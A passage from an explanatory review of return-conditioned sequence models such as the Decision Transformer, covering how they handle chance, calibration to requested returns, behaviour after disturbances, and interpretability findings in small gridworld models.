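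ESPER changes the number attached to each record. Instead of the return that a player happened to get, it uses the average return of players who behaved in the same way. It has three stages:

1. A network sorts the trajectories into clusters. A second network tries to predict the next state from the history, the action and the cluster label, and the sorting network is trained to make these predictions worse. This discourages labels that reveal how chance events turned out. Putting everything in one cluster would also achieve this, so the labels must help a third network predict the players' actions.
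2. Another network estimates the average return for each cluster.
3. A return-conditioned network learns to predict the recorded actions as usual, but receives these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling game, the clusters can be the three actions. Every large gamble then gets the label −5, the average return for that action, including those that won 5. Every small gamble gets −2.5 and every safe choice gets 1. Only safe choices have the label 1, so a model asked for 1 always plays safe. A user who asks for −5 gets the large gamble, even though no single game can end with that return.

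Yang and colleagues remove luck more directly. Their method replaces the return with a learned summary $z$ of the rest of the episode, and requires that

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t;z\mid h_t,a_t)=0,\qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1};z\mid h_t,a_t)=0 .$$

MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The summary may contain information about the player's future actions, but none about chance outcomes. Earlier methods limited the total amount of information about the future. Yang and colleagues argue that this forces a bad compromise, because a limit strict enough to exclude information about luck also removes information about actions.

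When the model runs, a program draws several summaries that are plausible from the opening state, estimates the average return for each, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's true average return then equals the estimate, provided that the data reflect the real environment and the networks fit perfectly. In one of their examples, one action gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 1%, and another always gives 10. Asking for a return of 100 selects the first action, which averages only 1, while their method selects the second.

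They tested the method on FrozenLake, where a player crosses a small grid of ice and may slip sideways. When the player who produced the training data moved at random 30% of the time, the Decision Transformer did about as well as their method. At 70%, it did little better than behaviour cloning, while their method still did reasonably well. So the problem can go unnoticed when the training data is good, just as it can in deterministic games. They also added noise to several simulated robots, and their method generally beat the Decision Transformer, with larger gains on harder tasks such as Humanoid.

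Yang and colleagues criticise ESPER for ignoring randomness in the rewards themselves, and for blending different behaviours that have the same average return. They also found that Paster and colleagues' theorem can fail for policies that see only the current state. In their counterexample, a player sets two switches in turn, and one cluster contains the runs in which the switches match. A policy that can't remember the first switch sets the second at random, so half its runs don't match, even though nothing in the game depends on luck. The version of the theorem stated above avoids this problem because its policy sees the whole history.

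*ACT*, by Gao, Wu and colleagues, conditions on advantage instead of return. In the gambling game, the safe action's advantage is about 3.17, because its return is 1 and the random players average −2.17. Both gambles have a negative advantage, whether or not they win. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) groups ACT with ESPER and Dichotomy of Control as methods for dealing with randomness and over-optimism.

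### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A sequence model can make a related mistake about hidden facts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. A model trained on the expert's records, but not given the prize's location, opens each box with equal probability. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because the expert always found it in the records.

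The prediction would be correct if the expert had opened the box. The expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is, but the model's own random choice isn't. Ortega and colleagues express the difference with the do-operator, which represents setting a variable from outside instead of observing it:

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1,\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\tfrac12 .$$

They call the mistaken certainty a self-delusion, and used five slot machines to show how it affects later choices. The best machine pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model sees past actions and payoffs, and imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best.

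Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If machine 3 were the best, the expert would choose it and lose with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If another machine were the best, that probability would be 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. A model that treats its own choice as the expert's therefore assigns a higher probability to machine 3 being the best after losing on it. If it counts only the payoff as evidence, the loss cuts the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to each alternative, to a third of what they were.

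Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each approach. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of these, it chose machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs. These runs are too few to estimate how often the failure occurs, but the calculation explains why it happens.

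The Decision Transformer can have the same problem because its input includes its own earlier actions, in the positions that held a recorded player's actions during training. The requested return can also cause a delusion. Ortega and colleagues argue that choosing a goal is itself an action, so conditioning on it as if it were an observation gives false information about hidden facts. In the gambling game, a recorded return of 5 proves that the gamble won, but a user's request for a return of 5 doesn't change the odds.

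If the state reveals everything the players knew, the model's own actions add no false evidence. Ortega and colleagues expect this condition to be nearly met in many domains. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) concludes that ordinary conditional probabilities can misrepresent the effects of actions only when a system both learns offline from another policy's data and can't observe everything relevant. A Decision Transformer always learns offline from such data, and it lacks relevant information whenever the recorded players could see something that it can't.

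Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an expert shows the action they would have taken at each point. This isn't possible with a fixed dataset, and they leave that case as an open problem. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that goal-conditioned models still lack a systematic approach, and proposes a cautious alternative that calculates a lower bound on the true probability of reaching the goal.

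### The comparison with decision theory

Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether people should treat their own choices as evidence. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn you had taken. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains that an evidential decision theorist calculates the expected utility conditional on each action, and can estimate it by watching similar agents in the same situation. Causal decision theory instead considers what the action would cause. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) represents this for a series of choices by applying the do-operator to the next action, which is also how Ortega and colleagues treat a model's own actions.

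Like an evidential decision theorist, a return-conditioned model uses only observed associations, but it conditions in the opposite direction. The theorist estimates the expected return given an action, while the model estimates which action a player probably took given the return. In the gambling game, an evidential theorist would find average returns of −5, −2.5 and 1 and play safe, as a causal theorist would, so evidential reasoning doesn't explain the model's bad bets.

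A commenter on *language models can be utility maximising agents* says that building an evidential agent from a predictor would require training a model to predict utility from actions, then adding a procedure that picks the action with the highest predicted utility. The Decision Transformer has no such procedure.

The prize-and-frog example is closer to the philosophical dispute, since anyone who conditioned only on the action in the expert's records would expect a prize in whichever box they opened. An evidential theorist can still avoid this mistake, because the records should come from similar agents with the same information. The expert's records don't qualify because the expert knew where the prize was.

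### Optimism or imitation?

The gambling result is good evidence against the view that a return-conditioned model maximises expected return. A maximiser with these data would choose the safe option whatever the target, as CQL did. The result is also evidence against the view that the model competently seeks its target return, because a model that did so would choose the safe option when the target was 1.

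A defender of the agent view could say that the model has a goal but is too optimistic about luck. When asked for 5, it takes the large gamble because it expects to win. A simple version of this explanation, in which the agent is certain of its luck, can be tested. Such an agent would be indifferent between the safe action and the small gamble when asked for 1, however poor the odds. But if the small gamble won only 1% of the time, about 2 of 200 small gambles would return 1, compared with all 200 safe choices, so a perfectly fitted model would take the small gamble only about 1% of the time.

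A more flexible version fits the original game exactly. In this version, the agent wants the requested return and picks each action with probability proportional to its chance of producing that return. For a target of 1, the safe action always succeeds and the small gamble succeeds half the time, so the agent plays safe two thirds of the time, as the model does. This agent doesn't always choose the best action, but it does have a goal. We can't distinguish it from an imitator here because the recorded players chose each action equally often.

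The three-button game described earlier can distinguish the two, because most of its recorded players press green. When asked for 5 coins, the clumsy agent would press green one time in three, and the imitator four times in five. More generally, researchers could change how often the recorded players choose each action while keeping the payoffs the same. An agent that knew the odds would have no reason to change its play, whereas an imitator would follow the new proportions.

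Calling the model optimistic is also ambiguous. A network that predicts future states might, when given a target return of 5, predict that the large gamble will win, which could naturally be called an optimistic belief. The Decision Transformer predicts only actions, so it can match the winners' choices without representing the gamble's outcome. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes such a model, when given a high target score, as trying to play like a human who gets a high score. In a game of chance, many of those humans may have just been lucky.

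Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. ESPER plays the gambling game perfectly, but its final network still learns only to predict recorded actions, with different labels. It also takes the large gamble when the user asks for −5, so it doesn't always seek high reward. Its choices in this game would be the same whether it was pursuing the requested average or imitating players whose behaviour earns that average.

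Yang and colleagues' method more plausibly pursues reward, because it compares several options and chooses the one with the highest expected return. But the search for more reward happens outside the policy network, as it does in Liu and colleagues' method.

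## Does the model deliver the quality it is asked for, and what happens when it is knocked off course?

When chance plays no part, a perfect imitator and a perfect target-seeker both achieve the return the user requested. Trained networks often miss it, sometimes by a wide margin. The direction of the miss can help show whether a network is imitating or seeking the target, and so can its behaviour after someone interferes with an episode halfway through.

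### A small model with three accurate targets

Calibration is how closely a model's average return matches the target. Researchers measure it by running the model many times at each of several targets. Joseph Bloom did this in *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023) with a very small Decision Transformer, which has one layer and receives only the target, the current view and the number of steps so far. It was trained on records of a reinforcement learner playing at different stages of its own training. The game takes place on a grid with a goal square in one corner and obstacles that move at random. Reaching the goal scores up to 1, and less the longer it takes. Hitting a wall or an obstacle scores −1 and ends the episode, and running out of time scores 0.

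The model obtained roughly the return it was asked for, on average, when the target was −1, 0 or about 1. Between those targets, the plot of obtained against requested return is S-shaped when it should be a straight line. No recorded episode ended with a return between −1 and 0, so the model had no examples to learn from in that range. Low positive returns, which a player gets by reaching the goal late, are rare in the records. The model obtained a return closer to 0.8 when asked for 0.3, which Bloom attributes to the data containing far more episodes with returns around 0.8.

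Bloom also thought that the moving obstacles made exact timing difficult. A commenter replied that early and late arrivals could still average out to the right number. Bloom accepted that this might happen with unlimited data, but suggested that training probably penalises arriving at the wrong time far less than confusing a win with a loss, so the network may not learn much about timing. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* describes Bloom's next model, MemoryDT, which similarly distinguishes success from failure but not early success from late success.

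### Robots, Atari games and simulated patients

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) tested larger models. For each dataset, they chose seven evenly spaced target returns between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recorded returns, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. On the simulated robots, the standard Decision Transformer's average error ranged from 7.2 to 37.3 points. On Atari, it was about 20 for Pong and 42.5 for Seaquest. On some datasets, the model earned about the same return whatever the target.

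They suspected that the network was making too little use of its return tokens. A transformer combines its inputs through attention. If $v_j$ is the information that token $j$ offers, the token at position $i$ receives

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. More weight on states therefore leaves less for returns. On one dataset from Ant, a four-legged robot, the first layer gave most of its weight to states and very little to returns-to-go. This is suggestive, but a token with a small weight can still have a large effect if its $v_j$ is large, and Tanaka and colleagues examined only one layer on one dataset.

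Tanaka and colleagues' Return-Aligned Decision Transformer gives returns more influence over the model's actions. It processes them separately from the states and actions, and adds an attention step that attends only to returns. It also uses the current return to rescale the network's representation of the current state. These changes reduced the average error by 44.6% on the robots and 65.5% on Atari. They made almost no difference on the HalfCheetah robot's medium dataset, where the error went from 36.9 to 36.3. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the very uneven spread of returns in that dataset. Some returns have very few examples, and a better architecture can't supply more.

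*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* compares six models on nine robot datasets, using at least 32 targets for each. Decision ConvFormer replaces attention with a filter over neighbouring time steps. QT and QCS use a learned value function to push the predicted actions towards higher returns. The paper's own model, Q-Align DT, also learns a value function, but uses it differently. During training, a program shifts all the returns-to-go in the window by a random amount $\delta$. If $a$ is the network's action before the shift and $a^\delta$ its action afterwards, the training penalises the network whenever it violates

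$$\operatorname{sgn}(\delta)\,\big(Q(s,a^\delta)-Q(s,a)\big)\ge 0 .$$

Asking for a higher return must not lead to an action with a lower estimated value, and asking for a lower return must not lead to one with a higher estimated value. The table gives each model's calibration errors, in points on a scale where an expert scores 100, and the total of its best scores on the nine datasets.

| Model | Average calibration error | Total of best scores |
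|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.39 | 685.4 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | 18.58 | not available for all nine |
| Decision ConvFormer | 17.86 | 739.8 |
| QCS | 32.81 | 812.3 |
| QT | 34.22 | 808.6 |
| Q-Align DT | 9.01 | 856.9 |

The Return-Aligned model's advantage over the standard one is much smaller here than in Tanaka and colleagues' own tests. This may be partly because this comparison uses the same range of targets for every dataset from a given robot, so some targets probably exceed the best returns recorded in the weaker datasets.

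Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Double Check My Desired Return*, took a more direct approach with a model called Doctor. They trained a transformer to fill in missing parts of trajectories and also to estimate the value of actions. When the model runs, a program draws many returns close to the target $R_t$ and has the network propose an action for each. If $q_i$ is the estimated value of proposal $i$, the program carries out the action with the smallest

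$$|q_i - R_t| .$$

Without this selection step, the average error on the Walker robot's medium dataset rose from 12.0 to 28.6. In a small maze where the reward is higher the closer the player is to the goal, Doctor scored 37.80, 46.85 and 80.16 when asked for 10, 40 and 80. A score of 10 may have been impossible, because the player would have to stay about 3.4 units from the goal for the whole episode.

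Pei and colleagues also used a simulated medical task in which the model chooses treatments for patients. The Decision Transformer hardly changed its behaviour when they raised the target from 40% to 80% of the highest recorded return. Doctor achieved better clinical results at the higher target, but with more adverse events.

### What a missed target implies

The strong form of the reward reading predicts that a model asked for very little will still earn as much as it can. QT and QCS come close to doing this. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* reports that such methods often favour the highest-value actions whatever the target, which explains how they can score highly but be poorly calibrated. On Walker's medium-expert data, QT's calibration error was 63.71, compared with 18.88 for the standard Decision Transformer. Researchers built this reward-seeking into QT and QCS by explicitly training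 them to favour actions with high estimated value.

The standard model errs differently. On HalfCheetah's medium data, it hardly responds to the target and seems to reproduce the typical behaviour in its training data. Its best score there in Pei and colleagues' comparison was 42.0, close to the 41.8 of a behaviour clone given no target, while Q-Align DT reached 65.3 with the same data. Someone who tried only low targets might mistake the standard model's behaviour for reward seeking. All of the data came from a single policy of middling skill, so there was little variety to imitate.

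Bloom's gridworld model is also hard to explain on the target reading. The model can reach the goal or survive without reaching it, and its input includes the number of steps taken. When asked for a return of 0.3, it could wait to enter the goal square until a win was worth about 0.3, but it enters much too early. A perfect imitator would also have waited, because the recorded players who earned 0.3 arrived late, so the model is neither a perfect target-seeker nor a perfect imitator. The error fits an imperfect imitator that falls back on common behaviour when it has few relevant records.

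In Bloom's data, however, the common returns are also among the highest, so a pull towards reward would produce the same error. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training the model on records in which most players earn a middling return. When asked for a rare return, the model should then drift towards the middle if it falls back on common behaviour, and upwards if it has a pull towards reward.

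Good calibration can also be misleading because an average hides the variation between runs. A robot that falls over immediately in half its runs and performs well in the other half can have the same average return as one that always moves at a moderate speed. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* averages 30 runs at each target before comparing the result with the target, so the two robots would score equally on its measure, even though only the second comes close to the target in any single run.

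### Losing on purpose or playing badly

A low target might make the network play clumsily, or make it use its skill to avoid reward. At a target of −1, Bloom's gridworld model walks into obstacles, as a clumsy player would. But it also avoids the goal square, which a clumsy player would sometimes enter by accident, so its failure looks deliberate.

An imitator would also avoid the goal. Every recorded player who entered the goal square received a positive return, so the episodes that ended with −1 contain no such move. The early reinforcement learner may have been trying to win throughout those episodes, but conditioning on −1 excludes every episode in which it succeeded, even by luck. An imitator given a low target therefore reproduces how players behaved in episodes that went badly, rather than everything that weak players did.

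The model's behaviour near walls is more informative. Hitting a wall also gives a reward of −1, so a model seeking the requested return could get it by walking into the nearest wall. The model appears not to do this, although it has learned to fail by hitting obstacles. Bloom attributes the avoidance of walls partly to the numerical code for the objects on the grid, which gave the network a strong bias against moving forward when facing a wall. The requested return didn't override this bias, even when hitting a wall would have been the easiest way to get it.

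Some models miss low targets simply because they control the robot badly. In one variant of Q-Align DT, the researchers stopped updating the value function before they trained the policy. At low targets, this model's robot often fell over in the first few steps and earned close to zero, far less than requested. A model that could competently pursue a low target would have kept the robot upright and moving slowly. The full version of Q-Align DT comes much closer to this, and its HalfCheetah robot runs more slowly at lower targets. Its control of speed also carried over to a task that penalises any departure from a set speed. Once the researchers had worked out which returns to request, it scored −142.3 on that task, while the standard Decision Transformer scored −764.6.

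*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* suggests that low targets are difficult because players can earn a low return in many ways. For example, a robot might move slowly throughout or run well and then fall. A network that averages the actions from these episodes might produce a movement that no recorded player made.

### MemoryDT when asked for nothing

In MemoryDT's game, the player starts beside a ball or a key. A corridor leads to another pair of objects, with a ball on one side and a key on the other. The player earns a reward for going to the object that matches the one at the start, and nothing for going to the other or running out of time.

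Bloom trained a reinforcement learning agent until it solved the game reliably, then recorded 24,000 episodes of its play. A third of the episodes used a sampling temperature of 1 and the rest used 5, which makes the choice of moves more random. If the odds of choosing one move over another are 99 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they fall to about 2.5 to 1 at a temperature of 5.

MemoryDT normally walks down the corridor, then turns and goes to the matching object when asked for a return of 0.9, or to the other object when asked for 0. In one arrangement of the objects, it turns towards the losing object 88% of the time when asked for 0. A player choosing at random among the seven available actions would do so about 14% of the time. Bloom takes this as a sign that the model does "know" which choice loses.

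The losing object is on the right, but a single right turn in this scene doesn't show that the model is heading for it. With a target of 0.9 in the same position, the model is uncertain, and its most likely moves also begin with right turns. The first two bring the object at the start back into view, and a third points the model towards the winning object. The model's normal route at a target of 0 is better evidence, since it goes all the way to the losing object.

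MemoryDT also spreads its probability over more actions when its target return is 0, especially when it has left its normal route. Some of these actions accomplish nothing, such as dropping an object it isn't carrying, and the model never gives them noticeable probability at a target of 0.9. A player trying to lose might behave like this, because wasting time is another way to earn nothing, but so might a player who had become more random.

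The imitation reading explains both findings. Suppose that 2% of the 8,000 episodes at the lower temperature fail, and 50% of the 16,000 at the higher temperature. Then there are 160 failures from the steadier player and 8,000 from the more random one. A return of 0 is therefore strong evidence of a high temperature:

$$\frac{8000}{8000+160}\approx 98\% .$$

When asked for a return of 0, an imitator copies the high-temperature player's scattered moves for most of the episode. At the turn that decides the result, it mainly copies players who went the wrong way, because those who went the right way usually won. It can therefore lose reliably even though no player in the records was trying to lose.

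### A strong loser and a confused winner

Suppose an observer who knows nothing about the training sees a player repeatedly walk to the wrong object. The player's moves would be the same whether it understood the game and wanted to lose, or wanted to win but believed that it should choose the object that doesn't match.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann turned this problem into a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a player's policy $\pi$ as the result of applying a planner $p$ to a reward function $R$:

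$$\pi = p(R).$$

The reward function represents what the player wants, and the planner represents how the player turns those wants into actions, including any mistakes. An observer who sees only the policy has to infer both. Let $p$ be a perfectly competent planner and $R$ the number of coins. A strong player who wants to lose has the policy $p(-R)$. Let $q$ be a thoroughly mistaken planner that, given any goal, does what would best serve the opposite goal, so $q(R)=p(-R)$. A player who wants coins but uses $q$ has the same policy as the strong player who wants to lose.

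More observations can't separate these players, because their policies agree in every situation. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help much either, since the two descriptions differ by little more than a minus sign. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs a further assumption about how the player plans or what it wants. They were writing about inferring human preferences, but their argument covers any policy. The same policy could also come from a player with no preferences, whose planner outputs that policy whatever reward function it receives.

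When asked for a return of 0, MemoryDT usually goes to the wrong object. A player who wanted to win but moved at random would sometimes win, so to fail this consistently the network must be using the object at the start of the corridor. This shows that it has the relevant information, but not that it wants to lose.

Return-conditioned models provide evidence that the imaginary observer lacked, because a user can give the same weights a different target. MemoryDT goes to the right object when asked for 0.9, so a mistaken idea of the rules could explain its behaviour at 0 only if the mistake appeared when the target fell. That seems unlikely, though the theorem permits a planner whose mistakes depend on the target. Bloom's knowledge of the training data is more helpful. The data include failed episodes of a player trained to win, and copying them would produce the same behaviour, so we don't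 have to choose between a strong loser and a confused winner.

### What happens after an interruption

Bloom built an app in which a user controls MemoryDT's moves from a keyboard while the screen shows which moves the network scores highly. The user can make a move the network would not have chosen and watch how the scores change.

The only important choice on the normal route is the turn at the end of the corridor. After the turn, the model goes forward even if the user turned it in the direction it didn't favour, except in the one arrangement where it looks back. A reward-seeker that understood the game would turn round when facing the wrong object. So would a perfect imitator with a target of 0.9, because any recorded player who turned the wrong way and still won must have turned back. The network may simply have learned that players go forward after turning, which is usually right in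 the records.

Other interruptions have a subtler effect. When a user takes the model off its normal route, it seems to start imitating the high-temperature player. An imitator would do this because its own past moves are part of its input. Suppose, as before, that 7,840 of the winning episodes came from the steadier player and 8,000 from the more random one. Suppose also that a certain odd move appears in 2% of the steadier player's winning episodes and 40% of the other's. Before the odd move, the chance that a winner is the more random player is about one half. Afterwards, it is

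$$\frac{0.40\times 8000}{0.40\times 8000+0.02\times 7840}\approx 95\% .$$

The user made the move, but the network cannot detect this and treats the move as evidence about the player. Ortega and colleagues' imitators made the same kind of mistake about their own actions. A target-seeker or reward-seeker able to recover would have no reason to become more random after one bad move.

Bloom mentions the drift only briefly and gives no measurements. Another possible cause is that a forced detour makes a return of 0.9 impossible, since later wins earn smaller rewards, and leaves the network with an unfamiliar combination of target and position. The program's subtraction can't be the cause. This game gives a reward only at the end, so the number the network receives stays the same throughout the episode.

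Tanaka and colleagues observed something similar to a disturbance on the Ant robot without interfering with the episodes. The standard Decision Transformer reached its target early and kept collecting reward at almost the same rate, so its return-to-go fell far below zero. The program tracked this surplus correctly, but the network hardly responded. The Return-Aligned model collected reward more slowly as its return-to-go fell, and ended much closer to zero. The standard model's behaviour is poor evidence of reward-seeking, because a network unaffected by the return-to-go would have done the same. The result is also good evidence that tracking progress with a program isn't enough to make the whole system pursue the target.

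### Separating the network from the program

If a model adjusts well after a disturbance, the reason may be the program that updates its return-to-go rather than the model itself. Researchers could test this by running each disturbance twice, once with the return-to-go updated as usual and once with it held fixed. The table lists three proposed tests of this kind.

| Disturbance | Number updated as usual | Number held fixed |
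|---|---|---|
| The game gives the player 4 free coins when 5 remain to be earned | The number falls to 1. A network that eases off may only be responding to the new number | The number stays at 5. A network that eases off must have detected the gain in some other way, such as from a score on the screen |
| A wall blocks the usual route in a game where every step costs 1 point | The number rises by 1 with each wasted step, and soon asks for a faster finish than is possible | A network that finds the detour can't be responding to a change in the number |
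| The user forces a bad move | The number changes if the move gains or loses reward | Any recovery must depend on the state and the history |

The free-coins test needs another control, in which the program lowers the number from 5 to 1 without giving the player any coins. If the model eases off as much as it does after a real gain, the number alone explains its behaviour. The fixed condition is also harder to interpret for a standard Decision Transformer, because its training teaches it to treat the number as the reward still to come. A network that earns 5 more coins is therefore following the number correctly. This condition is a fairer test of models like Kumar and colleagues', which receive the same target throughout each training episode. To hit that target after a windfall, such a model would have to keep track of its progress.

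Researchers also have to decide which returns-to-go to hold fixed, since the input includes several earlier ones. According to *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, in theory only the latest should affect the action. A trained network may still use the others, and lowering every return-to-go in the window by the same amount would hide the drop that normally signals a reward.

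Blocking a route with a new wall makes the scene unfamiliar, which could disrupt any network, whether or not it has a goal. Researchers could therefore compare the result with the effect of a similar wall that blocks nothing. As with failures to stitch, they would also need to check that the model can follow the detour, by starting it there. If it can, and it handles the harmless wall but keeps walking into the one that blocks its way, it is probably repeating a habit.

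Researchers could force a bad move and continue from the position it produces, but record a more typical move in the history that the network receives. If the network plays well with the altered history but badly with the accurate one, it was probably treating the mistake as evidence of a weaker player.

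## What has been found inside models conditioned on return or skill?

Disturbing a network, even in a carefully controlled way, shows only how it behaves, and different computations could produce the same moves. Researchers have therefore looked inside a few small models to see how a requested return, or a player's skill, affects the choice of action.

### How researchers look inside

A transformer keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. Both add their output to the running vector. At the end, the network converts the vector into a score for each action, and a higher score means a higher probability.

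Attribution splits an action's score into a sum of contributions from each part of the network. Ablation removes one part's output, or replaces it with its average, to see which behaviour changes. Activation patching copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another and measures how much the output changes. Probing trains a simple classifier to read some fact, such as the position of a chess piece, from the network's internal values.

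A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not be using it. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports that earlier researchers used linear probes to find features in maze-solving networks, but then struggled to intervene on them. The evidence that a network uses the information is stronger when researchers also change the internal value and the behaviour changes as predicted.

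### A one-layer model among obstacles

Following a suggestion by Paul Colognese, Joseph Bloom analysed the one-layer model for the gridworld with a goal square and moving obstacles. The model has two attention heads and uses 128-dimensional vectors. Bloom left out some of the usual non-linear steps to make attribution easier.

The model's behaviours resemble rules that map a target and a feature of the scene to an action. One such rule is "if the target is −1 and the goal is ahead, turn". Bloom tried to locate these behaviours by ablating each part of the network:

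| Part removed | Target return | What the model then does |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | −1 | Enters the goal square from above |
| Head 1 | 0.9 | Walks into obstacles |
| MLP | −1 | Enters the goal square from the left |

So at a target of −1, the model relies on different parts of its network to avoid the same square, depending on which side it approaches from. This looks more like a set of separate habits than a single calculation that entering the square would earn too much. But a small network might spread a single calculation over several parts.

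The requested return affects the choice of action quite directly. When an attention head passes on information from the return token, the token itself adds about 1.13 to the score for moving forward relative to turning right. When something is in front of the player, head 1 attends less to the return token and more to the state token. Through this head, an obstacle in the state lowers the score for moving forward, and the MLP amplifies the effect. The model can therefore avoid a collision without estimating how much a collision would reduce its reward.

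Some preferences arise before the target has any influence. In Bloom's rough calculation, a wall directly ahead contributes −3.17 to the preference for moving forward, an obstacle 0.14 and the goal square 1.42. So the model leans towards the goal by default, and a low target has to suppress this. The default could be read as an underlying desire for reward, but imitation would probably produce it too, because successful episodes were common in the training data.

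The history of the model supports this second explanation. The input represented a goal as 8 and an obstacle as 6, and early versions avoided both. Bloom corrected this by showing the network the final steps of episodes more often during training, without changing the reward for reaching the goal.

Bloom calls this work a proof of concept and doesn't consider any of it rigorous evidence. The training settings were also chosen partly to make the model interpretable. When a commenter remarked on how neatly the ablations separated the behaviours, Bloom saw no strong reason to expect such neat separation in larger models.

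### Patching MemoryDT

MemoryDT, the model that has to find the matching object, is larger, with three layers, eight heads per layer and a window of nine time steps. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Bloom used activation patching to trace how the starting object and the target affect the turn at the end of the corridor.

Let $d$ be the score for turning left minus the score for turning right. Bloom compared an original run with one in which the input had been changed, then restored individual internal values from the original run. The measure of success was

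$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{changed}}}{d_{\text{original}}-d_{\text{changed}}},$$

which is 1 if restoring a value brings back the original preference completely and 0 if it has no effect.

When Bloom changed the starting object from a key to a ball, $d$ went from −0.07, which is almost no preference, to −8.28, a strong preference for turning right. Patching showed that information about the object moves directly from the only observation that shows it to the latest observation, where the network chooses its action.

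Bloom then changed the target at every time step, which moved $d$ from −0.07 to −5.10. Restoring the output of one MLP recovered 0.87 of the original preference, but restoring the next layer's MLP recovered nothing. Bloom found this strange and suspected a mistake. The result could be real, because the first MLP's output stays in the running vector and can affect the final scores without going through the second MLP.

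Bloom's description of this test says that no action is clearly favoured at a target of 0, but elsewhere the same post says that this happens at 0.9 and that one action has a fairly high probability at 0. Bloom may have swapped the two targets in the write-up. The test suggests that one MLP is important for using the target, but it doesn't show what that MLP computes.

### Decoys that change MemoryDT's choice

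In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) made more progress in explaining how the model represents the starting object. MemoryDT has a separate learned vector for each combination of object and position in its view, such as "key, two squares to the left". It adds up the vectors for everything in view to form the state token.

The starting object appears at different positions as the player moves and turns. Bloom and Bailey collected the vectors for keys and balls at several of these positions and found the direction in which the vectors varied most. This direction separated keys from balls wherever they appeared, so Bloom and Bailey interpreted it as a general feature for whether the starting object is a key or a ball.

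They tested this interpretation on a kind of scene that never occurred in training. The starting object is a key, but two balls are added to the first observation, in the places where a starting object would appear from other points on the route. If the interpretation is right, the model should behave as if it had started beside a ball.

The prediction was largely correct. The decoys usually had 80% to 90% of the effect of swapping the starting object, and at most 92%. Changing the feature directly inside the network affected the choice similarly, and the decoys also worked on a second model trained on the same data. Single decoys were less consistent. In one arrangement, a decoy at one position had 43% of the effect of both together, while a decoy at the other had 3%.

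Bloom and Bailey ran these tests at a high target and at a target of 0. Reversing the feature often reversed the turn at both targets, though it failed in one arrangement at the high target. So, as its behaviour had already suggested, MemoryDT generally uses the same information about the starting object when it goes to the losing object as when it wins.

No one has yet explained how the target turns "go to the matching object" into "go to the other one". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, distinguishes features, which describe what a network represents, from circuits, the interacting parts that produce behaviour. Bloom and Bailey identified a feature but not the circuit that uses it.

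Unpublished results reportedly suggest that MemoryDT detects distinct ranges of target return. If so, the network may represent the target as a category, such as success or failure, rather than as an amount. That would fit its inability to distinguish early success from late success.

### Adding the target at the last stage

*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* argues that only the latest return-to-go should matter in theory, because the earlier ones add only past rewards, which are redundant if the states and actions already reveal everything relevant about the current situation.

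The paper's Decoupled Decision Transformer gives the transformer only states and actions. The latest return-to-go enters afterwards, by rescaling and shifting the transformer's output. If $x_i$ is one of the numbers in that output, after a standard normalisation, the new number is

$$x_i'=(a_i+b_i\hat R_t)\,x_i+c_i+d_i\hat R_t ,$$

where training sets $a_i$, $b_i$, $c_i$ and $d_i$. A small final network converts the result into an action.

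This model averages 82.6 across nine robot datasets, compared with 75.0 for the ordinary Decision Transformer. Nearly half of the gain comes from one dataset, Hopper medium, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. When the researchers hid the earlier returns-to-go from an ordinary Decision Transformer, its average hardly changed, at 75.3, so including them had done little harm. Most of the improvement seems to come from how the latest return-to-go enters the network.

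In the decoupled model, the transformer processes the history identically whether the user requests a return of 10 or 100. The network can therefore score highly on these robot tasks without searching its history for moves that would add up to the requested total. The transformer could instead describe the situation, and the final stage could then select, say, a faster or slower stride. Both an imitator and a simple target-seeker could work this way.

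The result doesn't show what happens inside an ordinary Decision Transformer, which can mix the target with the history from its first layer. The paper also reports only scores, so it is unclear how well the decoupled model would meet a low target. A model that ignored its target and always played well could score well on the same comparison.

### A chess model that infers who is playing

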